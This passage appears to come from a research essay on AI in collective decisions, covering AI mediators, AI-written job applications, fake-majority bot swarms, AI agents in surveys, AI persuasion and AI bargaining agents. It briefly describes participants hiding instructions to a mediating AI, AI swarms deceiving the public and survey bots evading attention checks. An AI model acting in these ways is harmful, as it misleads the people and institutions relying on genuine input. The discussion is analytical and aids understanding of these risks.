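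In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" to mean things that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. They present this common ground as preparation for a vote or a negotiation. They also ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

Their example of successful deliberation is the reform of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other affected people argued over the trade-offs, and the result was a formula that weighs ten variables. The process took 20 years. An AI mediator might have shortened it considerably, but the new formula took effect because a national system for allocating kidneys already existed. The fishers of Alanya had no such system when they started, and spent more than a decade developing their rules. Some of that time presumably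 went on arguments that a mediator could have shortened, but the fishers also had to try the rules out at sea, which no mediator can speed up.

An agreement also has to last when some people wanted a different outcome. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had an AI interview people about their experiences of a policy issue and displayed what they said alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment, 181 participants saw decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who explored the display regarded the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust. People who think a decision is fair may be less inclined to undermine it, but the experiment measured only attitudes and did not test compliance.

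### Objections and replies

A system that optimizes for approval may learn to write statements so general that nobody could object to them. Tessler and colleagues accept that this could happen in large groups, although they found the statements informative in groups of five. They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. This might keep the text specific, but it could also drop minority views. If 100 residents share an unusual view and one sits at each table, their view could disappear from all 100 statements in the first round.

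Other critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. A columnist in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews complains in *Ένα γυαλόχαρτο για τη δημοκρατία* ("Sandpaper for democracy") that the machine plays down minority views to reach unanimity. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreements. Their figures on the weight given to minority views also count against the columnist's complaint, at least for groups of five.

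The machine also keeps participants from interacting directly, which is why *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls it "a very controlled form of deliberation". *Computation and Deliberation*, a CACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues agree that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, and that this could make an agreement harder to carry out. But they point out that privacy lets people say what they really think, and that a small meeting leaves out most of the people its decision affects.

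AI can also help people who do talk directly. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested how to word messages in divisive online conversations. They gave it to only one person in each conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak. Neither changed their position on the policy.

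Whoever runs the mediator also has power over the outcome. In the voting-age example, an operator who removed draft C from the list would make draft A win, since A beats B by two to one. The vote would look fair to the participants, who wouldn't know that a compromise was missing. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had shifted opinion in their citizens' assembly, but the charity experiment shows that an AI facilitator can change a group's decision without anyone intending it. Parisi and colleagues found that participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the outcome, so their trust is a poor safeguard. The follow-up paper proposes showing people the machine's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes, but leaves open who should train and run such a system.

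Participants can also cheat. Suppose Ana writes that a trial in local elections would be an insult and that she would rather keep the voting age at 18. The machine then predicts that she ranks C last. Each draft wins one comparison and loses one, all by two to one, which puts A back in a three-way tie. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on honest answers and that people might learn to manipulate it with practice.

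### Fast facilitation

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes a more ambitious tool called fast facilitation. An AI would briefly interview between 3 and 300 people, each at a time that suits them. It would map where they agree and disagree, do background research, and work out who is most likely to know something that would change how the group sees the issue. It would then propose a statement or a next step for people to approve or object to, and revise it until it had broad support.

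Forethought considers this fairly feasible and cites the Habermas Machine as evidence that people find such help useful. It is less sure that current models can accurately map a discussion in progress. The tool would also have to be quicker and more pleasant to use than methods that use less AI. It would have to withstand participants who lie or hide instructions to the AI in their answers and, in any open online process, fake participants. Forethought suggests keeping the process transparent so that others can look for abuse, which is harder when the interviews are private. For confidential information, it suggests separate services that could confirm a claim without revealing the information behind it.

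*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives that take part on each person's behalf. It argues that human attention is now the main limit on AI mediation, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The risk is that the representatives agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. In two comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right.

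Adoption may be uneven as well. Forethought expects businesses to take up facilitation tools because they save money, while governments and diplomats move more slowly. The tools could also be expensive to run, which would favour wealthy users. The groups that find it hardest to coordinate, such as whole societies and rival states, might then be the last to get help.

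## Cheap text and the loss of signals people coordinate by

An AI mediator can only work with what people tell it, and in the Habermas Machine experiments the participants wrote their opinions themselves. Outside an experiment, people who want to act together have to judge who is serious, often by how much effort someone has made. A member of parliament who gets 500 individually written letters about a hospital closure learns that 500 people cared enough to write, but she learns very little if a program could have written them all in a minute.

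### Why effort carries information

Economists call an effort like this a costly signal. Others can learn something true about the person who makes it because it is too hard to fake. Michael Spence set out the theory for job markets in 1973.

Suppose two people apply for a job worth 3 to either of them. One is capable and quickly sees what the task involves, so writing a letter tailored to the job takes her time and effort worth 1. The other would struggle through the job description, and the same letter would take him time and effort worth 5. The employer can't see who is capable, but she hires only people who send a tailored letter. The capable applicant writes one and gains 3 − 1 = 2. The other doesn't, because he would lose 2 even if he got the job. The employer therefore hires the right person, even if the letter contains nothing useful to her.

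If AI reduces the effort of writing a letter to 0.1 for both applicants, both apply, because each has an even chance of the job, worth 1.5. The employer then has two good letters and picks the wrong person half the time.

The letter worked because writing it took one applicant much more effort than the other. If it had taken them 1 and 1.2 units of effort, both would have written it. So making applications harder again will restore the information only if the added difficulty falls more heavily on the people the employer wants to avoid.

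### Cover letters on a freelancing site

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool, which writes a letter at the click of a button. Employers can't see which applicants used it.

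To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a letter that nearly copied the worker's other letters scored zero on those five. They also measured the time each worker took between opening the job description and applying, which averaged only about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

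Even this small effort was informative. Workers who took longer wrote more tailored letters, and those with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers took this into account when hiring. A letter one standard deviation better raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was about $149.

By 2024 the same improvement was worth about $15. Letters written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written letters, those that took longer to write scored lower. Across the site, a high score no longer predicted that the job would be done well.

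Those results were measured, but Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to study the effect on who gets hired. They estimated a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the letters and left everything else unchanged. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. This is because employers choose more on price, and the better workers on this site tend to need higher pay. Wages fall by 5 per cent. Employers lose almost nothing, because they pay less for the worse workers they hire.

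In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what employers on the site did in the months around the tool's launch. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent, while the correlation between replies and the site's reputation score, which reflects past work, rose by 22 per cent. They found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, but they call this finding preliminary, and their data end five months after the launch.

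So employers lost one signal and turned to another that is harder to fake. This may have limited the damage, but a newcomer has no past work to show. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, 84 per cent of applicants had never won a job on the site.

Writing with AI can also remove a misleading signal. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill and colleagues (2026) found in experiments on hiring and start-up investing that giving applicants ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9 per cent less accurate in judging them. But accuracy improved for applicants from countries where English is not the main language, perhaps because employers had been judging them partly on their English.

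### Interviews, limits and deposits

An employer who can no longer trust letters could interview everyone, which used to be too expensive. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviewers on about 70,000 applicants at a recruitment firm. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. An earlier summary of the paper also reports 17 per cent higher retention after 30 days. The experiment compares AI interviewers with human ones, so it doesn't show how much of the information employers used to get from letters they can get from interviews.

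Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, came closer to that question. All 1,108 candidates in their first experiment had completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report. The rest had only the CV and a computer-generated score of how well it matched the job. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had picked whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46 per cent passed, against 29 per cent of the others. In a second experiment, in a live hiring process with 34,493 applications, the gap was 20 percentage points. The first gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points, and the second is compatible with no effect. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI interviewer.

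Part of the benefit seems to come from checking candidates' claims. In the second experiment, about one in five candidates who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96 per cent of such judgements.

The burden falls on applicants, who must spend 30 to 40 minutes on the interview, and three-quarters of the people invited never completed it. Completing it could itself be a useful signal if the keenest applicants were the ones who stayed, and Aka and colleagues found some evidence that they were. But they also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues, with about 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States, in which a required AI-evaluated interview put off the most qualified applicants and women in particular.

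Freelancer.com already limits how many jobs members can apply for. Cui and colleagues report that in 2023 a free member could apply for 6 jobs a month, a member paying $4.99 for 50, and one paying $8.95 for 100. A limit like this should make people choose their applications more carefully. But the $8.95 plan also included the AI writing tool, so the members who could apply most often could also apply with the least effort. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards.

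A deposit would separate the two applicants in the earlier example better than a fee would. Suppose each must put down 5 and loses it if the work is bad. The capable one fails one job in ten and loses 0.5 on average. The other fails eight in ten and loses 4 on average, which is more than the job is worth to him. An AI-written letter doesn't change these numbers unless AI also does the work, in which case the employer may not mind. But a deposit shuts out anyone who doesn't have 5 to spare, and somebody honest has to judge the work, because an employer who keeps the deposit gains by calling good work bad.

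### Manufactured majorities

Citizens also take cues from how many other people seem to agree with them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will make it possible to fake a majority. It describes a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices, and adjust to the reactions they get, with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to catch because they posted the same text at the same times.

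The argument starts from the value of independent opinions. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If one person instead posts from 101 accounts, the majority is right only as often as that person is, and less often if that person wants to mislead. A reader who can't tell these cases apart will treat one person's opinion as if 101 people had reached it independently.

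False majorities could also affect what people do, because many will join a strike or protest only if they expect enough others to come. A swarm could bring them out to an empty square, or convince them they are alone when they are not. It could also sustain the kind of mutual fear that keeps Alexander's country of electric shocks going.

Schroeder and colleagues present most of this as a projection that depends on how platforms are designed and what they reward, but they cite some documented cases. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and a pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. In the best-known earlier operation, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, but 1 per cent of users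 saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran those accounts by hand, which limited how fast they could work and adapt. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured a swarm changing the outcome of a public decision.

People may also stop believing one another. If readers suspect that most posts are fake, they may rely on follower counts, official badges and existing fame, much as the employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores. That would make it harder for ordinary people to be heard.

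Platforms could look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. But people in a real organised campaign also act alike and at the same time, so a strict detector could shut down the kind of coordination it was meant to protect. Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. A swarm could abuse these shields by falsely reporting its opponents.

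### AI answers in surveys

Governments and researchers also use surveys to find out what people want, and here the evidence is firmer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in questionnaires as a believable person would. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), it passed about 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks, which are trick questions designed to catch careless respondents and simple bots.

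The fact that an agent can pass the checks doesn't prove that many do. In a reply, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and conflate different risks. One member of Rothschild's team works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal they submitted the reply to rejected it. However, *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) concludes that AI-generated answers already seem to be appearing in real surveys of programmers.

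*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that software could recognise answers written entirely by AI, but did little better than guessing in the more serious case, when an agent had completed the whole survey. Given one human and one agent, it could pick out the agent 61 per cent of the time, which rose to about 75 per cent when it looked for patterns across all of a respondent's answers. At that accuracy, a researcher who threw out every suspicious response would lose many honest ones.

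Another approach is to set a task that only people can do. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a number that viewers can see only because of the way it moves. In a trial, 99.5 per cent of 182 people read it correctly, and none of the AI models tested at the time could. Newer models may be able to, and people with poor eyesight would need an alternative. The test also shows only that a person was present at that moment, and that person could then let an AI answer the questions.

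### Proof of personhood

The more ambitious version of this idea is proof of personhood, a way to show that a real person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. If each person could hold only one such proof, 500 messages about a hospital would again have to come from 500 people.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents. Biometric checks, such as face or iris scans, create privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if anyone can link an account to their name. They therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously, using cryptography to protect their privacy, and reverifying accounts periodically because thieves can take them over. They report no trial of such a system.

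Even a perfect proof-of-personhood system would restore only part of the information that the member of parliament used to get from letters. She would know how many people had sent a message, but not whether they had spent an hour on it or clicked a button. People could also rent out their accounts. In the earlier hiring example, proof of personhood would not help the employer, since both applicants are human.

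Schroeder and colleagues also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $120,000 a year, which might stop a small fraudster but not a state. The fee would also be an obstacle for some poor users and for anyone without a bank card.

### AI against expert persuaders

Making a well-informed argument used to require work, so listeners had some reason to take a speaker with many facts seriously. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared how well AI systems and people persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose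 the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well.

| Persuader | Points by which opinion moved, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

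These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention.

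The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Across groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered, and participants mostly couldn't tell. One possible explanation is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would make it another signal that used to take effort and that AI can now fake. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate this explanation from others.

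A tool that checked claims during a conversation could give listeners information they lack. The AI interviewers caught false skills on CVs, which suggests such checks can work when the claim is about the person being questioned. Checking a political argument is harder, and the tool's operator could read private conversations unless the tool ran on the listener's own device. The tool also wouldn't remove the AI's advantage in persuasion. Accurate claims persuaded people about as well as false ones, so a campaign could choose only the true facts that favoured its side.

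The AI lost its advantage when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A platform could impose a similar limit on automated accounts, but it would first need to identify them.

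## Bargaining by AI agents and the first market experiments

AI has made application letters so easy to write that employers learn very little from them, but it might do more good by making bargaining cheap. Software that bargained at a cost of a few cents could save deals too small to justify the usual expense, like the one between Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser, who had only $1 to gain between them. Krier wants everyone to have an AI delegate, an agent that bargains or acts for one person or organisation. He hopes that delegates will settle the many small conflicts that arise when something convenient for one person causes noise, smoke or a lost view for another.

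### A truck and a street

One of Krier's examples is a diesel delivery truck whose shortest route runs past the home of a child with asthma. Today the truck can drive there for free, or the council might ban all trucks, including those on urgent trips. In Krier's scheme, the family's delegate takes the asthma into account and sets a price for letting the truck in. The truck's own agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and picks the cheaper one.

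Suppose the street has 40 households. The family asks $1.50 and the other 39 ask 2 cents each, so entry costs $2.28. If a detour would cost the delivery company $3 in fuel and time, the company pays and the truck drives through, but if it would cost $2, the truck goes round. With no rule the truck would drive through in both cases, and with a ban it would go round in both, so the fee does better than either. Krier would let the price fall to zero for a neighbour in labour who needs the fastest way to hospital.

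The example assumes that the residents start with a right to clean air. If the law instead let trucks use any route, the residents could offer up to $2.28 to keep the truck away, which is enough if the detour costs $2 but too little if it costs $3. The truck takes the same route as before in each case, but any payment now goes from the residents to the company. Krier accepts that bargaining cannot settle who should start with the right. He calls this a constitutional choice and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics.

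He also accepts that the route may change after all. A family may want $1.50 to put up with the fumes but be unable to pay that much every time a truck comes by. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect.

Differences in wealth cause a bigger problem. If a rich street and a poor street have equally sick children, the poor residents will ask for less to let trucks through because they need the money. All the trucks will then go down their street, even though every deal is voluntary. Krier proposes several remedies. The state could pay for a basic delegate for everyone, much as it pays for public defenders. Ten thousand residents could have their delegates form a coalition and set one price for a factory's emissions. On some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, every resident's agent would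 have an equal vote regardless of money. Voting addresses the problem most directly, but it would still take a political decision to settle which questions get a vote and which get a price.

The delivery company might also refuse to pay. Krier says that the state must keep its courts for such cases, but $2.28 is too little to sue over, so he would rely mostly on reputations and on escrow, where a third party holds the money in advance. The state would also have to handle harms that no payment would make acceptable. Krier admits that the scheme can do little to stop someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, because such a person isn't looking for a deal. The scheme also can't easily bind a ruler, who has no court above him, and it leaves out rival states, which have no common court.

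### The economists' version

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary markets in *The Coasean Singularity*. They expect agents to appear first where people already hire a human go-between or use a large platform, as many do to find jobs, homes or dates. Some preferences are easier to explain to an agent than others. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and an agent that gets a few of them slightly wrong may pick the wrong house.

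Agents can also hold out longer than people. People settle partly because haggling takes up their time, whereas software can bargain with many landlords at once and start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

Shahidi and colleagues see the largest gains in procedures that economists have long admired but that require too much of ordinary people. In one, called deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and this continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to try. In the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. But every applicant has to rank every job, and hardly anyone would rank a thousand. An agent could draft the ranking from a conversation about what the person wants.

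Without such a procedure, agents may clog the market by making applications easy to send. If 1,000 people each apply for 5 jobs, employers have 5,000 applications to read. If each person's agent applies for 200, they have 200,000. This is a small multipolar trap, because nobody can safely send fewer applications while others send more. The number of applications per job on Freelancer.com had already doubled after ChatGPT's release. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with charges and limits. They mention a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge AI agents for visiting. Platforms may therefore deliberately restore some of the friction that agents remove.

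AI agents may lower prices less than one would think. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers charge the same price for the same product, but it largely didn't. Firms may now make their prices harder for agents to compare. Platforms may also supply shoppers with agents, which Shahidi and colleagues call "bowling-shoe" agents after the shoes that bowling alleys lend their customers. Platforms could use these agents to steer shoppers towards whatever suits the platform. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall.

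### Deals that fail even when talk is free

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even if haggling took no time, effort or money, worthwhile deals can still fail when only the buyer knows what the item is worth to the buyer and only the seller knows what it is worth to the seller.

In the standard example, a seller has one item. The lowest price she would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay are each somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each person knows only their own number. A trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer's number is higher than the seller's, which is true half the time, and the average gain from a worthwhile trade is 1/3. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain over all meetings would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

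In sealed-bid bargaining, a buyer and a seller each submit a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The buyer has a reason to bid less than his value, because a lower bid means a lower price, and the seller has a reason to ask for more than her cost. In one equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy, a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

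| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Bid | Ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | They trade at about 0.57 and gain 0.6 between them |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.58 | They don't trade, and lose a gain of 0.1 |

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* is at least 1/4 above *c*. That happens 28 per cent of the time, whereas *v* exceeds *c* 50 per cent of the time, so about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail. These are the trades with the smallest gains, so the average gain falls by only about 16 per cent, from 1/6 to 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure yields a higher average gain in this example, as long as both sides can walk away and nobody else puts in money.

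Outside money would solve the problem. The buyer would pay the cost the seller reports, and the seller would receive the value the buyer reports. Neither could improve their own price by lying, so both may as well tell the truth. But if the value is 0.9 and the cost is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.9. An outsider has to supply the other 0.6, the entire gain from the trade.

A faster or cleverer delegate doesn't remove this limit, because the theorem already assumes that bargaining takes no time or effort. The 84 per cent figure doesn't apply to every trade. If the buyer's value were certain to be above the seller's cost, a fixed price between the two ranges would capture all the gains from trade. The loss also shrinks in a market with many buyers and sellers, because anyone who exaggerates can lose the trade to somebody else.

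Krier argues against planners because no official can know what a quiet street is worth to each household. A household's AI delegate might have this information, but the household usually gains by keeping it private. If delegates did report these values honestly, an official could use them to set the truck's fee without any bargaining. So as AI gets better at learning what people want, it could become more useful to planners as well as to bargainers.

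### Holdouts

Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the sellers couldn't push up the price. A company that needs every plot is an easy target for holdouts, people who block a deal that needs everyone's consent in order to get a higher price. Krier discusses a developer who wants to build an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood and has to find a price that every homeowner will accept.

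Unanimity is hard to reach even if nobody is greedy. If a deal needs the consent of all 100 homeowners, and each independently consents with probability 0.95, it passes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

Raising the offer doesn't help much. Suppose the least each homeowner would truly accept to put up with the building is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $10,000. The harm to all 100 then comes to about $500,000, and the developer would gain $750,000, so the building is almost certainly worthwhile. But if he offers each of them $7,500, a quarter of them on average will refuse. If he offers $9,500 each, or $950,000 in total, the chance that all 100 accept is still only 0.6 per cent. For an even chance he would have to offer about $9,930 each, or $993,000.

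George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1990) showed that the difficulty is general. If the lowest payment each person would accept is private and anyone can refuse, the chance of a deal falls towards zero as the group grows, however the payments are designed, unless the developer can afford to pay everyone close to the maximum. In a large group, one person's claim rarely decides whether the deal goes ahead. A homeowner who would accept $3,000 therefore risks little by claiming $10,000, and the developer has to pay her nearly $10,000 to give her a reason to be honest.

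Krier proposes that homeowners pool their delegates in a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price she would accept, the software makes the developer one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that exaggerating would then be pointless, since a homeowner who did so could prevent the deal but couldn't raise her own payment.

This is right as long as no member's number affects the common price. But suppose three homeowners would accept $2,000, $2,000 and $8,000, and a developer would pay up to $15,000. The total harm is $12,000, so the deal is worthwhile. If the developer splits $15,000 equally, each homeowner gets $5,000, and the third refuses because she would be worse off. Paying all three $8,000 would cost $24,000, which is more than the developer will pay. The club could pay her more than the others, but then every member has a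 reason to claim that they need $8,000 too.

Krier would also tax people on the prices they declare, a version of an idea named after the economist Arnold Harberger. At 2 per cent a year, a homeowner who declares her property to be worth $10 million to block a project would owe $200,000 a year. That should stop people from declaring absurd prices year after year, but it works less well against someone who raises her price the week the developer appears. Each extra dollar she declares costs her 2 cents in tax and brings in a dollar if he pays, so exaggerating is worthwhile whenever she thinks the chance of a sale is above 2 per cent. Fixing declarations well in advance would help, but the tax would still fall on people who honestly declare a high price because they love their homes.

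Krier's last remedy, which he considers more important than the tax, is for people who block a project to compensate everyone else for what they lose. Renters and commuters who would have gained from new housing rarely organise, and he expects their agents to add up the losses and claim compensation. The renters would then have a reason to exaggerate, and a homeowner who must pay to refuse wouldn't really have a veto any more. This might be a better rule than the present one, but it replaces consent with an estimate of losses that somebody has to enforce.

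Voting avoids most of this problem. If only 90 of the 100 homeowners have to agree, and each does so with the same 0.95 probability, the deal has about a 99 per cent chance of passing, though as many as ten people may be overruled. Krier's truck example has a small version of the same problem, because all 40 households breathe the same fumes and each can add a little to its fee in the hope that nobody else does. AI can help a large group find out much sooner that it won't agree unanimously, but some compulsion will usually still be necessary.

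### Do agents find better deals?

Large companies, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, have started to use AI negotiators for supplier deals (MIT Sloan, 2026). Researchers have tested agents in games and artificial markets, where they can calculate the best possible result and measure how close the agents come to it.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with people. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew only their own values for the colours. On every turn, one player proposed a swap, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" criticised the player's own ideas, and a "delegate" played the turn by itself. The same model ran all three, and players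 could always ignore the help.

Only access to the delegate significantly increased groups' total gains, yet 44 per cent of players liked the advisor best and just 19 per cent the delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own proposals in every game, but players who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. When one player used a delegate, players without help gained 21.6 per cent more, apparently because better offers were available. Zhu and colleagues assigned the kinds of help at random, but players chose when to use them, so the effect of delegating is less certain than the effect of having a delegate available.

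Agents also do well when they bargain only with each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies only when both sides have private information.

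However, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. At the delay costs Liang and Xu assumed, the extra rounds destroyed 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gain. Software can complete three rounds in seconds, so the loss would be much smaller in many real deals. The delay would matter more if a manager had to approve each offer.

A market with many sellers is harder, because an agent has to find the right seller before it can bargain. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all run by AI agents. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the dish cost $11 on average, a meal that met all her requirements was worth $22 to her, so buying it for $10 left her $12 better off. If the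 restaurant had no live music, the meal was worth nothing to her and she lost $10.

When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of search results, although easier search should improve results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see.

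The agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived. In tests with three offers, they chose the first 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from buying a faster computer than from improving its food, and its rivals would have to do the same. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025 with fairly simple instructions, and newer models may compare offers more thoroughly. But a bias shared by all the agents could do more damage than the varied mistakes of human shoppers.

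The only one of these markets with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell and buy. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then bargained in the office chat system without consulting them again. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for the same snowboard that the buyer already owned, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

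Most participants said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were volunteers from an AI company, spending their employer's money. The experiment also didn't include a market in which people did their own haggling, so it can't show that the agents found more to gain than the participants would have themselves.

None of these experiments included anything like Krier's truck. Each deal needed the consent of only the two parties trading. A swap in the chip game could change what the third player could trade later, but the two who swapped didn't need that player's consent or have to compensate them for the effect. The experiments support the claim that agents can cheaply arrange ordinary trades, but they didn't test the harder claim about noise, fumes and buildings.

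### Who gets the larger share

Anthropic also ran a hidden experiment alongside the real market. Agents bargained in four separate copies of the market, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, a considerable advantage given the median price of $12. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

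People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Some of those deals may have created new gains, and others may have been taken from people with Haiku, but a higher price for the same bike only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

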